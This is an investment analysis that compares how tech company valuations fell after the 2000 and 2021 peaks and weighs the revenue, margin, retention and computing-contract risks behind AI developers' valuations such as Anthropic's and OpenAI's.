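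Business results can settle the question much sooner. Before the listing, PitchBook calculated that the $965 billion valuation required a gross margin of 40% to 50% and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. PitchBook estimated it at about 44% in the second quarter, so the margin requirement looked plausible. If the margin was below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's value would fall by 70% to 81%. No prospectus could confirm the 2030 revenue, which was still four years away, and investors who paid $83 a share needed that revenue to be even higher.

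## Technology companies repriced after the 2000 and 2021 peaks

Investors who bought technology shares in 1999 or 2021 were also paying for revenue they expected years later. Most of those years have now passed, so we can check how much of that revenue the companies earned and what happened to their share prices when it fell short.

The table covers eight well-known falls. Unless otherwise noted in a cell, the revenue column compares the year of the low with the year of the peak.

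| Company | Peak | Low | Fall | Time taken | Revenue change | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (online retail) | $106.69 a share, Dec 1999 | $5.97 a share, Sept 2001 | −94% | 22 months | +90% | Regained its peak in Oct 2009 |
| Webvan (online groceries) | about $8 billion, Nov 1999 | nothing, July 2001 | −100% | 20 months | 13-fold from 1999 to 2000, partly through a takeover | None |
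| WeWork (office space) | $47 billion, Jan 2019 | about $8 billion, Oct 2019 | −83% | 9 months | +90% on 2018 | Bankrupt in Nov 2023 |
| Klarna (consumer payments) | $45.6 billion, June 2021 | $6.7 billion, July 2022 | −85% | 13 months | +21% in kronor, about +3% in dollars | $15.1 billion in Sept 2025, $5 billion in Nov 2026 |
| Stripe (payments for businesses) | $95 billion, Mar 2021 | $50 billion, Mar 2023 | −47% | 24 months | +56% (payments handled) | $159 billion in Feb 2026 |
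| Instacart (grocery delivery) | $39 billion, Mar 2021 | $9.9 billion, Sept 2023 | −75% | 30 months | +66% | About $11 billion after its first day of trading |
| Airtable (online spreadsheets) | $11.7 billion, Dec 2021 | $2.25 billion, Aug 2026 | −81% | 56 months | +208% | Agreed sale |
| Miro (online whiteboards) | $17.5 billion, Jan 2022 | $1.79 billion, Sept 2026 | −90% | 56 months | not public | Agreed sale |

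The Airtable and Miro sale prices include the companies' cash so that they can be compared with their post-money valuations. All seven companies with revenue figures increased their revenue while their prices were falling, including the two that later went bankrupt.

### The Nasdaq after March 2000

The Nasdaq Composite index fell 78%, from a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002. It then had to rise about 4.5-fold to recover, and did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015.

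People kept adopting the internet throughout. In Pew Research Center surveys, about half of American adults used it in 2000 and nearly six in ten did in 2002. The Census Bureau put American online retail sales at about $28 billion in 2000 and $45 billion in 2002. Investors who correctly expected the internet to change shopping could still lose most of their money.

Most of this fall must have come from buyers expecting less growth or wanting a bigger reward for the risk, because higher interest rates can't explain it. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which should have made distant profits more valuable, but the Nasdaq kept dropping for most of 2002.

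Interest rates probably mattered more after 2021. The Nasdaq fell 36% between November 2021 and December 2022, while the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to more than 4%. The index had returned to its old peak by the end of February 2024. Expected profits at the largest technology companies had mostly held up, so their shares could recover once investors stopped lowering the value they placed on those profits.

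Funding for private companies stayed scarce for much longer after 2000 than after 2021. American venture investment fell around 80%, from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, whereas it roughly halved between 2021 and 2023. According to data from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, venture funds started in 1999 and 2000 did little more than return their investors' money, on average, over more than a decade. Funds started in the mid-1990s returned several times what investors put in, because many had sold their shares during the boom.

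### Amazon and Webvan

At its 1999 peak, Amazon was worth about $37 billion, or 22 times that year's revenue. By September 2001 it was worth roughly 0.7 times its revenue over the previous year. The multiple fell 97%, slightly more than the share price, because revenue had grown.

Amazon's sales kept growing, but much more slowly, rising 169% in 1999, 68% in 2000 and 13% in 2001. In early 2001 its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders that the company was stronger than ever, although its shares had lost more than 80% in a year. He had good evidence, since Amazon had grown from 14 million customers to 20 million and was losing far less on each dollar of sales. But the slowdown badly disappointed shareholders, who had paid prices based on several more years of growth like 1999's.

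Amazon also came closer to failure than its later success suggests. In February 2000, weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, it borrowed €690 million (about $680 million) by selling convertible bonds in Europe. That June, Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of money within a year. At the end of March 2001, it had about $640 million in cash and securities, less than it had raised from the bonds. Without the bonds, Amazon could have cut spending sooner, but it might also have had to sell shares at a ruinously low price.

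Investors who bought Amazon shares at the peak waited almost ten years to break even. The company's revenue grew 31% a year for a decade, reaching $24.5 billion in 2009, 15 times its 1999 level. But the fall in its price-to-revenue multiple to about 2 offset nearly all of that growth, and dilution offset most of the rest.

Webvan listed in November 1999 and ended its first day worth about $8 billion, roughly 600 times that year's revenue of $13 million. By then it had agreed to a programme of about $1 billion to build automated warehouses in 26 cities, although its first warehouse had not yet made a profit. In 2000 it lost $453 million on revenue of $178 million, or about $2.54 for every dollar of sales. Amazon lost 51 cents per dollar of sales that year, and much of the loss came from writing down its investments in other internet companies.

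More customers would have helped Webvan only if they had arrived faster than the company added warehouses. Webvan was losing money too fast to survive on its own, and it closed in July 2001 after investors stopped funding its losses. Its fall in value therefore doesn't need to be divided between lower revenue and a lower revenue multiple. Online grocery delivery was a sound enough idea for Instacart to revive it a decade later, mostly by sending shoppers to existing supermarkets instead of building warehouses.

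### WeWork's prospectus

WeWork leased buildings for long terms, fitted them out and rented out desks and offices on short contracts. In January 2019, SoftBank bought new WeWork shares at a $47 billion valuation. That August, WeWork published a prospectus showing a 2018 loss of $1.9 billion on $1.8 billion of revenue, and about $47 billion of future lease payments. It also disclosed that its chief executive, Adam Neumann, part-owned buildings that WeWork leased and held shares with 20 votes each.

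Within about five weeks, WeWork and its banks were considering a valuation as low as $10 billion. Neumann resigned as chief executive, and the company withdrew the listing on 30 September. In October, SoftBank rescued the company at a valuation of about $8 billion and offered existing shareholders $19.16 a share, down from $110 in January.

WeWork's valuation fell so sharply because investors lowered their estimate of what its growth was worth. Wider market conditions can't account for a fall of that size, since interest rates were coming down and share prices were near record highs. WeWork's revenue in the first half of 2019 was also double that of a year earlier.

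SoftBank had presumably seen most of the facts before it invested, and WeWork had been reporting its losses to bondholders since 2018. The prospectus revealed some damaging details, but it also let hundreds of investors judge a price that one buyer had set. Those investors were warier than usual because Uber and its rival Lyft had both fallen below their listing prices that spring.

The $47 billion valuation applied the price of new shares to the whole company. In the January deal, SoftBank reportedly also bought existing shares at about half that valuation. Measured from roughly $23 billion, the fall to $8 billion is 65% rather than 83%.

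### Klarna's two falls

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, was valued at $45.6 billion in June 2021. It was still discussing valuations of up to $60 billion in February 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna’s Valuation Slashed by $39 Billion Amid Fintech Rout* (2022), and then lowered its target several times. In July 2022 it raised $800 million at a valuation of $6.7 billion.

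Klarna's revenue grew 21% in 2022, to 19.3 billion kronor (Oladipupo, 2023, *Klarna's Revenue Increases 21% to $1.85 Billion in 2022*). But the krona had weakened against the dollar, and most of Klarna's investors measure value in dollars. Klarna (2022) reported net operating income, a measure of revenue after some costs, of $1.6 billion for 2021. In 2022 it rose 20% in kronor but was still about $1.6 billion in dollars.

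Klarna's total revenue was $1.9 billion in 2022, according to the prospectus figures listed by the share-data site Stockopedia. Its growth rates imply revenue of about $1.85 billion in 2021. Because revenue barely changed, the whole fall in Klarna's valuation came from the drop in its multiple of revenue, from about 25 to 3.5.

The earlier worked example gives a rough estimate of how much of that drop in the multiple came from higher interest rates. In that example, higher rates alone cut a fast-growing company's price by 36%. The same cut would bring Klarna down to $29 billion.

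Deal terms might explain a similar amount. The 2022 investors bought common equity, according to The Block's *Klarna valuation cut to $6.7 billion in $800 million fundraise* (2022), so their price included no payment for protections. If the 2021 investors paid 56% more than a common share was worth, the average gap in Gornall and Strebulaev's study, removing that premium as well would leave about $19 billion. Worse expectations would then have to explain the remaining 64% drop to $6.7 billion. If the 2021 shares had few protections, expectations would have to explain more of the decline.

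Klarna blamed the market for its lower valuation. Its statement, quoted in Mobile Marketing Reads' *Klarna raises $800 million as valuation plunges 85% to $6.7 billion*, pointed out that listed competitors had fallen 80% to 90% from their peaks. The comparison suggests that little of the fall was specific to Klarna, but it doesn't show that the market was wrong about the whole industry. Lenders that borrow money pay more for it when interest rates rise, and Klarna had an operating loss of $980 million in 2022.

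By 2024, Klarna's revenue had reached $2.8 billion and its operating loss had fallen to $121 million. The company listed in September 2025 at $40 a share, or about $15.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Sequoia Capital Reaps $2.7 Billion Gain on Klarna Bet in IPO* (2025). This valuation was 125% above the low. Revenue growth accounted for about half of the increase, and a rise in the ratio of valuation to revenue from 3.5 to 5.4 accounted for the rest.

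Klarna's recovery did not last. Its shares closed their first day at $45.82, according to SiliconANGLE's *Klarna rises 14.6% in NYSE debut* (2025), but were below $40 by 26 September. Bloomberg's *Klarna Sinks Below IPO Price as Fintech Competition Heats Up* (2025) attributed the slide to competition and worries about interest rates. Klarna's revenue still grew 25% in 2025, to $3.5 billion.

Klarna cut its full-year forecasts in August 2026, and its shares fell as much as 22% in a day despite solid second-quarter results (Faridi, 2026, *BNPL Fintech Klarna Group's Shares Plunged Sharply On Updated Guidance*). Third-quarter revenue then passed $1 billion, but profits missed expectations and the outlook disappointed investors again (wallstreetONLINE, 2026, *Klarna wächst rasant*).

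By mid-November, Klarna was worth $4.98 billion, or 1.27 times its yearly sales, according to Stock World's *Klarna Aktie*. That was a quarter less than its valuation in the 2022 down round, even though its revenue had about doubled since then. Investors who bought in that round, after the valuation had fallen 85%, have also lost money.

### Stripe and Instacart

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, fell much less and recovered fully. In March 2021 it raised $600 million at a $95 billion valuation, selling about 0.6% of the company. Two years later it raised $6.5 billion at a $50 billion valuation, selling 13%. It wanted the money for its staff, whose stock awards were about to expire, and for the taxes on those awards. To sell that much, Stripe probably had to accept a lower price than its most eager investors would have paid.

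The interest-rate effect from the earlier example would have cut $95 billion to about $61 billion, leaving only an 18% drop to explain. A bigger sale and slightly lower expectations could easily account for that.

Stripe doesn't publish its revenue, but it reports the total value of the payments it handles, which grew from $640 billion in 2021 to $1 trillion in 2023 and $1.9 trillion in 2025. In February 2026, investors bought shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $159 billion.

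| | Valuation | Payments in the year | Valuation per $100 of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | $95 billion | $640 billion (2021) | $14.80 |
| March 2023 | $50 billion | $1 trillion (2023) | $5.00 |
| February 2026 | $159 billion | $1.9 trillion (2025) | $8.40 |

Stripe set a record valuation because its business had tripled, even though its multiple was still 43% below the 2021 level. Investors who bought in March 2021 have gained 67% in almost five years, or about 11% a year before dilution. That return is respectable but below the 25% a year that many late-stage investors hope for.

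Instacart raised $265 million in March 2021 at $125 a share, which valued the company at $39 billion. The value of groceries ordered through Instacart had quadrupled in 2020, when many people were avoiding shops. Growth then slowed to 20% in 2021, 16% in 2022 and 4% in the first half of 2023. Instacart listed in September 2023 at $30 a share.

Revenue held up better than orders, partly because Instacart earned more from advertising, and the company made a profit of $428 million in 2022. Its valuation still fell from 21 times revenue to a little over 3. Higher interest rates explain some of the drop, but the growth figures suggest that buyers in 2021 had also mistaken a one-time jump in demand for the start of a trend.

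Instacart cut its internal valuation to $24 billion in March 2022, 18 months before the listing, which gave new employees a lower and more realistic price for their shares. The listing completed a repricing that was already under way. Through 2025, the shares stayed below half of the $125 that private investors had paid.

### Airtable and Miro

Investors valued Airtable at $11.7 billion when it had about $156 million of annual recurring revenue, according to SaaStr, a publication for software founders. That was 75 times revenue, or roughly 66 to 70 times excluding the company's cash. Bending Spoons is paying 2.7 times revenue, also excluding cash, so the multiple fell by 96% while revenue tripled.

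Dividing the fall this way attributes all of it to the multiple and leaves out the growth that Airtable's 2021 price required. With the inputs used for the example company, including an exit at 8 times revenue after five years, Airtable needed to reach $5.6 billion of revenue to justify that price. Its revenue would have had to grow 105% a year, faster than the 92% it had just grown.

On that path, Airtable would have had about $3.9 billion of recurring revenue by June 2026. It had $480 million, about an eighth of that, and its multiple was about a third of the 8 that the path assumed. The revenue shortfall therefore contributed more to the valuation shortfall than the lower multiple did, even though Airtable's revenue never fell.

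The slowdown may also have been worse than the final growth rate suggests. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Airtable's revenue growth at 60% in 2022 and 50% in 2023, when revenue reached $375 million. If revenue reached $480 million in June 2026 after growing slightly more than 20% in a year, it was a little under $400 million in June 2025. Revenue would then have grown less than 7% in the 18 months after the end of 2023. Either Sacra's estimate for 2023 is too high, or Airtable almost stopped growing and then partly recovered.

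SaaStr disputes the idea that Airtable sold too cheaply to a buyer known for cutting costs, because the company hired an adviser to find buyers and large buyout firms with money set aside for software did not offer more. One of those firms, Thoma Bravo, paid 2.2 times revenue for the software company Verint, though it paid 6 to 7 times for others. SaaStr also notes that new AI tools let people without programming skills build apps, something Airtable had long promised its customers.

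Airtable's valuation fell gradually. Its shares traded at a valuation of around $4 billion early in 2026, Gioino reports, and one estimate in July put them at $47.93 each, or about $3 billion for the company. The sale price was a quarter below the July estimate. Shareholders kept slightly more than the sale price reflects, because Airtable moved Hyperagent, a young AI business, into a separate company before the deal.

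Who lost money depends on the share terms. SaaStr assumes that every investor has a standard 1x preference, which nobody has confirmed. If so, investors holding about 25% of the shares would collect 57% of the proceeds, and those who paid $187.28 a share in 2021 would get their $735 million back. Common shareholders would receive $18 to $25 a share, 87% to 90% less than the 2021 price.

Without a preference, the 2021 investors would have received only about $141 million and might well have opposed the sale. The preference therefore helped make the deal possible, at the other shareholders' expense.

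Miro raised $400 million in January 2022 at a post-money valuation of $17.5 billion, and described itself as profitable (Miro, 2022). In September 2026 it agreed to be acquired by Bending Spoons. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Miro, valued its shares at about $1.79 billion and the business excluding cash at $1.355 billion. KSL put recurring revenue at around $600 million, so Bending Spoons is paying about 2.3 times recurring revenue for the business excluding cash. Miro did not publish a comparable revenue figure for 2022, so we cannot tell how much of the fall in valuation came from a change in revenue and how much from a lower multiple of revenue.

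The preference may have favored late investors even more at Miro, where the 2022 investors bought 2.3% of the company. A standard 1x preference would give them $400 million, or 22% of the sale price, compared with about $41 million without it. Each 1% held by other shareholders would receive about $14 million, down from $175 million at the 2022 headline valuation. Some shareholders are also putting $295 million of their proceeds into new Bending Spoons shares, so their final return depends on how Bending Spoons performs.

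Neither company was forced to sell. Airtable had $965 million of net cash and had stopped losing money in late 2024. Miro's founder wrote in the company's announcement that it had "operated profitably", and its $435 million of net cash was nearly as much as the $476 million it had raised in total. Both companies could have waited for higher prices, but their owners apparently didn't think it would be worthwhile.

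### The rest of the 2021 unicorns

These companies are famous largely because their prices fell so far. Fortune (2022) asked PitchBook for the largest down rounds of 2022, and Klarna's was the steepest on the list. The whole group of 2021 unicorns is a better guide to how far prices typically fell.

Stanford finance professor Ilya Strebulaev counted 354 companies that became unicorns in 2021. By early 2025, only 20 of them, or 6%, had exited. Six had held IPOs, four had listed by merging with shell companies, and ten had been acquired, several for less than $1 billion.

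According to Carta figures from around the same time, fewer than 30% of the 2021 unicorns had raised money in the previous three years, and almost half of those had done so in a down round. So about 14% of the group had accepted a lower price, and about 15% had raised money at the same price or a higher one. The other 70% or so had no new price. On this evidence alone, the share of 2021 unicorns worth less than their old valuation could be from about 14% to 85%.

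The 59% average discount on companies that last raised money in 2021 suggests that the true figure is towards the top of that range. If the 70% that have not raised money since then were all worth 59% less, the companies that have would need to be worth an average of 2.4 times their 2021 valuations for the whole group to break even. Common shares may explain part of the discount, but the required multiple would still be about 1.8. Nearly half of the companies that raised money did so in down rounds, so the others would need very large gains.

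A few companies rose far above their 2021 valuations. The security company Wiz became a unicorn in 2021 and was valued at $6 billion by the end of that year, and Google agreed in March 2025 to buy it for $32 billion. That $26 billion gain would offset the complete loss of 26 companies worth $1 billion each. Ramp and its rival Brex were both right about the demand for company cards, but their valuations moved in different directions. Ramp's rose from $3.9 billion in August 2021 to $32 billion in November 2025, while Brex sold itself to the bank Capital One for $5.15 billion, about 58% below its peak, according to SaaStr.

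Most of the 2021 unicorns are probably worth less than investors paid, but a fund that owned Wiz or Ramp may still have done well. A fund can't be sure until it sells, and few have been able to. Emily Zheng of PitchBook told Garfinkle that, excluding the year's giant listings, exits in 2026 were as weak as they had been every year since the pandemic.

### Which falls were permanent

Webvan and WeWork needed outside money to keep operating, and their existing shareholders lost everything or nearly everything. Amazon also needed outside money, but it had raised enough before the market fell. Companies that had cash, or whose business covered its own expenses, had time to recover.

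Making money or generating cash did not guarantee a recovery. Instacart, Airtable and Miro all did one or the other, but their valuations stayed far below the peak. Amazon and Stripe, the two companies that got back to their old prices, kept growing quickly for years after the fall. Amazon's revenue grew 31% a year over the decade to 2009, and Stripe's payments grew 31% a year from 2021 to 2025. Airtable averaged a similar rate, about 28% a year, but most of its growth seems to have come in the first two years.

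Growth restored a company's valuation only when investors also believed that profits would follow. Klarna also grew fast, by more than 20% a year from 2022 to 2025, but it made very little profit. Investors who once paid 25 times its revenue now pay little more than one times revenue.

A company's starting revenue multiple was a better guide to whether its valuation would recover than the size of its fall. Amazon recovered from a 94% loss, while Instacart hadn't recovered from a 75% loss. At 75 times revenue, Airtable could triple its revenue and still lose four-fifths of its value.

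Eight companies are too few to prove any of this, and an investor at the low could not have known the most important fact, how fast each company would grow afterwards. Amazon's shares, for example, hit their low on 28 September 2001, two days before the end of a quarter in which its revenue was almost unchanged from a year earlier.

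## How AI companies' revenue and costs change the risk

Airtable was able to stop losing money after its growth slowed, partly because online software costs little to provide to each extra customer. AI costs more to provide because every answer uses computing power. Companies that develop AI models often agree to buy that power years before they know how much of it they can sell, while many of their customers can cut their spending at any time. An AI company's implied path can therefore be less secure than a software company's, even when its revenue grows much faster.

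### What annualised revenue includes

AI companies grow so fast that last year's revenue is soon out of date, so they often report annualised revenue instead. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews description quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI also reportedly combines subscriptions with projected usage (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

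The usage part of annualised revenue is less reliable. If a bank spends $10 million in 28 days on having AI rewrite an old computer system, it adds $130 million to annualised revenue, even if the project ends the next day. A pilot, in which a customer tries a product before deciding whether to adopt it, has the same effect. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already cut back on Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost.

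Anthropic's actual revenue has so far been consistent with its annualised figures. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, which falls between the annualised figure of $65 billion in July and Sacra's estimate of $80 billion at the end of October. But the annualised figures show growth slowing more than the quarterly results do. They rose 23% in three months, about half the 47% growth in third-quarter revenue. Even at 23% a quarter, revenue would more than double in a year.

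### How OpenAI's growth figures fit together

In early November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the business had grown 70% in the third quarter, but Ehsan notes that she gave no dollar figures. Days later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported growth of nearly 50%. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan.

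These figures can all be true, because a quarter's revenue covers all three months, while annualised revenue at the end of the quarter reflects only the most recent sales. Friar may have meant annualised revenue, which would have risen from about $29 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. A steady climb between those levels would have produced $9.9 billion of revenue during the quarter, almost exactly what OpenAI reported.

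| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter, if December is flat too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $6.7 billion | $10 billion (+49%) | $12.5 billion (+25%) |
| Annualised revenue at the end | about $29 billion | about $50 billion (+70%) | about $50 billion (0%) |

As the last column shows, OpenAI could report 25% quarterly growth for the end of 2026 even if its sales stopped growing in September. Quarterly revenue wouldn't show the full slowdown until the spring.

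OpenAI had earlier indicated that annualised revenue for September was $70 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). If annualised revenue had climbed steadily from $29 billion to $70 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been about $12.4 billion, not $10 billion. The $70 billion may have included sales that OpenAI doesn't normally count as its own revenue, or it may have been an overly optimistic estimate.

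Two flat months are too few to show that OpenAI has stopped growing. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and a better model could revive sales. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. But OpenAI is 20% below plan, having expected about $62 billion by now, so investors who paid for rapid growth have less time left to get it.

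OpenAI's operating loss before stock-based pay rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Journal. Other reports put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion because they include $2.6 billion of stock-based pay.

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. But its revenue rose by $3.3 billion while its costs rose by $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.25 of extra costs. Some of those costs are for developing future models, and OpenAI could cut them if it had to, though it might then fall behind its rivals.

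### How firmly customers are committed

A software company often sells subscriptions that last a year or more, so it knows much of next year's revenue in advance. Anthropic, by contrast, had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. Most of its revenue next year depends on customers continuing to use its products.

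An AI company can also lose a large share of its revenue if a few big customers leave. Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a draft prospectus described by 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Investors have guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer rival models.

This risk has since fallen. Sacra reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest supplied about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half. The number of customers paying at least $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 in early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. It had reached nearly 2,000 by the time of the October prospectus.

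That last count comes from *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The article also reports that, according to Anthropic, 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic would lose this revenue by enforcing its rules, but if it doesn't enforce them, it may be helping competitors build cheaper substitutes.

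Sales through partners make AI companies' revenue harder to compare. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, an AI company that reports gross counts $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while one that reports net counts $80 of revenue, for the same profit. Anthropic reports gross and OpenAI reports net, according to Live in the Future, a website that cites Reuters Breakingviews.

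If cloud companies kept a 20% fee on half of Anthropic's sales, subtracting those fees would reduce its third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to $15.3 billion. The fee would have to be more than 80% to bring revenue down to OpenAI's $10 billion. The accounting difference therefore probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, but it can mislead an investor who applies the same revenue multiple to both companies.

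### What 900% retention means

The best evidence against the fear that customers will leave is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which it put at approximately 900%. This measure is the amount that customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. A result of 100% means increases in spending exactly made up for cuts and departures.

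The revenue figures in Anthropic's prospectus provide a rough check on the 900% figure. The company had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If the customers from that quarter now spend nine times as much, they account for $12.6 billion of the latest quarter's $17 billion, leaving $4.4 billion for customers who joined during the year. That split is believable, so the 900% is consistent with the company's total growth. PitchBook's cautious estimate in June, before the prospectus, was 140%, which was less accurate than the optimistic estimates.

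The figure could be this high even if the typical customer's spending hasn't risen, though EconoTimes takes it to mean that this spending rose about ninefold. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 million last year. If one now pays $81 million and the other nine still pay $1 million, retention is 900%.

Retention this high also can't last. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at 23% every three months, total revenue would be 2.3 times as high after a year. Retention would then be at most about 230%, even if all the growth came from existing customers. That would still be far above the 100% to 130% common at software companies. A drop from 900% to 200% shouldn't surprise or alarm investors unless they paid a price based on higher retention.

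Customers may be able to spend much more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. As models improve, they can do longer and more complex jobs, so a customer's spending can rise without adding users. Rapid progress in AI could therefore keep revenue growing faster than past base rates suggest. But a customer that spends so little on AI could also stop without much disruption.

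### Thin margins and falling prices

Revenue growth adds less to a company's value when serving customers costs more. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. This spending rose by about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. It includes the cost of training new models, so these figures understate the gross margin.

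The jump came partly because Anthropic had too little computing capacity under long contracts and bought $5 billion of it at short notice, which costs significantly more. Nolan reports that its operating profit before stock-based pay and charitable charges still rose slightly, although the margin fell from 19% to 15%. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit for the quarter instead of a loss. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion of cash over nine months, while Webvan's never generated more cash than they used.

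A low gross margin leaves less room for price cuts. Suppose a software company and an AI company each have revenue of $100 million and other costs of $40 million. The software company spends $20 million serving its customers, and the AI company spends $55 million, close to what PitchBook's margin estimate for Anthropic implies. The software company makes a profit of $40 million, and the AI company makes $5 million.

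If both companies cut prices by 10% and usage doesn't change, the software company still makes a $30 million profit, while the AI company loses $5 million. To recover its old profit, the software company needs 14% more usage and the AI company needs 29% more. If the AI company's cost of serving each request also falls by 10%, it needs only 11% more usage. Price cuts are therefore a serious problem mainly when prices fall faster than costs.

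The prices AI companies charge per token, a word or part of a word, have fallen quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens of input to Opus 4, then its most capable model, and $75 for a million tokens of output. Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20, or 73% less, so a customer would have to use almost four times as many tokens to spend as much. Anthropic has protected its revenue partly by selling a more powerful model, Fable 5.1, for $10 and $50.

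Anthropic estimates that price cuts and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. So far, higher usage has easily outweighed the cuts.

### How long a lead lasts

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A software company can often sell much the same product for years, but Anthropic has to replace its main product about twice a year with one good enough to keep its customers.

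Most customers moved from one Anthropic model to the next, so the 80% figure doesn't show that they would otherwise switch to a rival. The best evidence of switching is how quickly the two leading laboratories have traded places. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to users' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in that quarter, then stopped growing around the time GPT-6.2 disappointed users. Many companies use both suppliers and move work to whichever has the better model.

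An AI company can recover from a bad quarter more easily than most earlier software companies could, because it can win back customers lost in the autumn with a better model in the spring. But an investor who assumes that a company will lead for several years is assuming that perhaps ten model releases in a row will succeed. If each release has a 90% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%.

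Open-weight models also put pressure on AI companies' prices. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so many companies can run the same model and compete on price. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released a very large one, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and Amazon released its first, Ergo, in December. A laboratory can still charge a premium for work that open models do badly. But as open models improve, they become good enough for more tasks, and the laboratory has to find new, harder tasks that still justify a premium.

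### When revenue slips and computing bills don't

Model developers have signed large contracts for computing power. Anthropic's prospectus lists about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, not all of it for computing. About $70 billion is due in the 12 months from September 2026, and $447.5 billion is due before 2031. An earlier draft listed infrastructure commitments of $518 billion or more, and Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of that amount.

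A fixed commitment magnifies the effect of a revenue shortfall on profit. Suppose a model developer expects $50 billion of revenue next year. It has committed to pay $30 billion for computing, whether or not it uses it, and has $15 billion of other costs, so it expects to have $5 billion left over. If revenue is 20% lower, at $40 billion, it is $5 billion short instead and would have to cut its other costs by a third to break even. If it paid only for the computing it used, and its use also fell by 20%, computing would cost $24 billion and it would still have $1 billion left over.

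The problem gets worse if the contracts assumed years of growth. In the table, the company planned to grow 50% a year and signed contracts based on that plan, but after the weak first year it grows 30% a year. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Planned revenue | Computing bill | Other costs | Planned cash | Actual revenue | Actual cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 15 | +5 | 40 | −5 |
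| 2 | 75 | 45 | 20 | +10 | 52 | −13 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 67.5 | 25 | +20 | 67.6 | −24.9 |
| Total | 237.5 | 142.5 | 60 | +35 | 159.6 | −42.9 |

The company's sales grew 30% a year, but its revenue over the three years is still a third below plan. It expected to generate $35 billion in cash and instead has to raise $43 billion. Investors would be deciding whether to provide that money just after the company missed its targets.

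The company may be able to rent out the computing it doesn't need. If it keeps only as much as its actual revenue requires, about $47 billion of capacity would be spare over the three years. Renting this out at cost would turn the deficit into a surplus of about $4 billion, but renting it out at half of cost would still leave the company nearly $20 billion short.

The outcome therefore depends on why the company's revenue fell short. If it lost customers to a rival, that rival will probably need more computing capacity and pay well to rent it. If customers everywhere want less AI than expected, every lab will have spare capacity and rents will be low.

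Signing too few contracts is also risky. Anthropic's third quarter was expensive because demand exceeded the computing it had secured, and a company that runs out of computing has to turn customers away. Some large contracts also allow early cancellation. Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the expected peak of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9 billion during the notice period.

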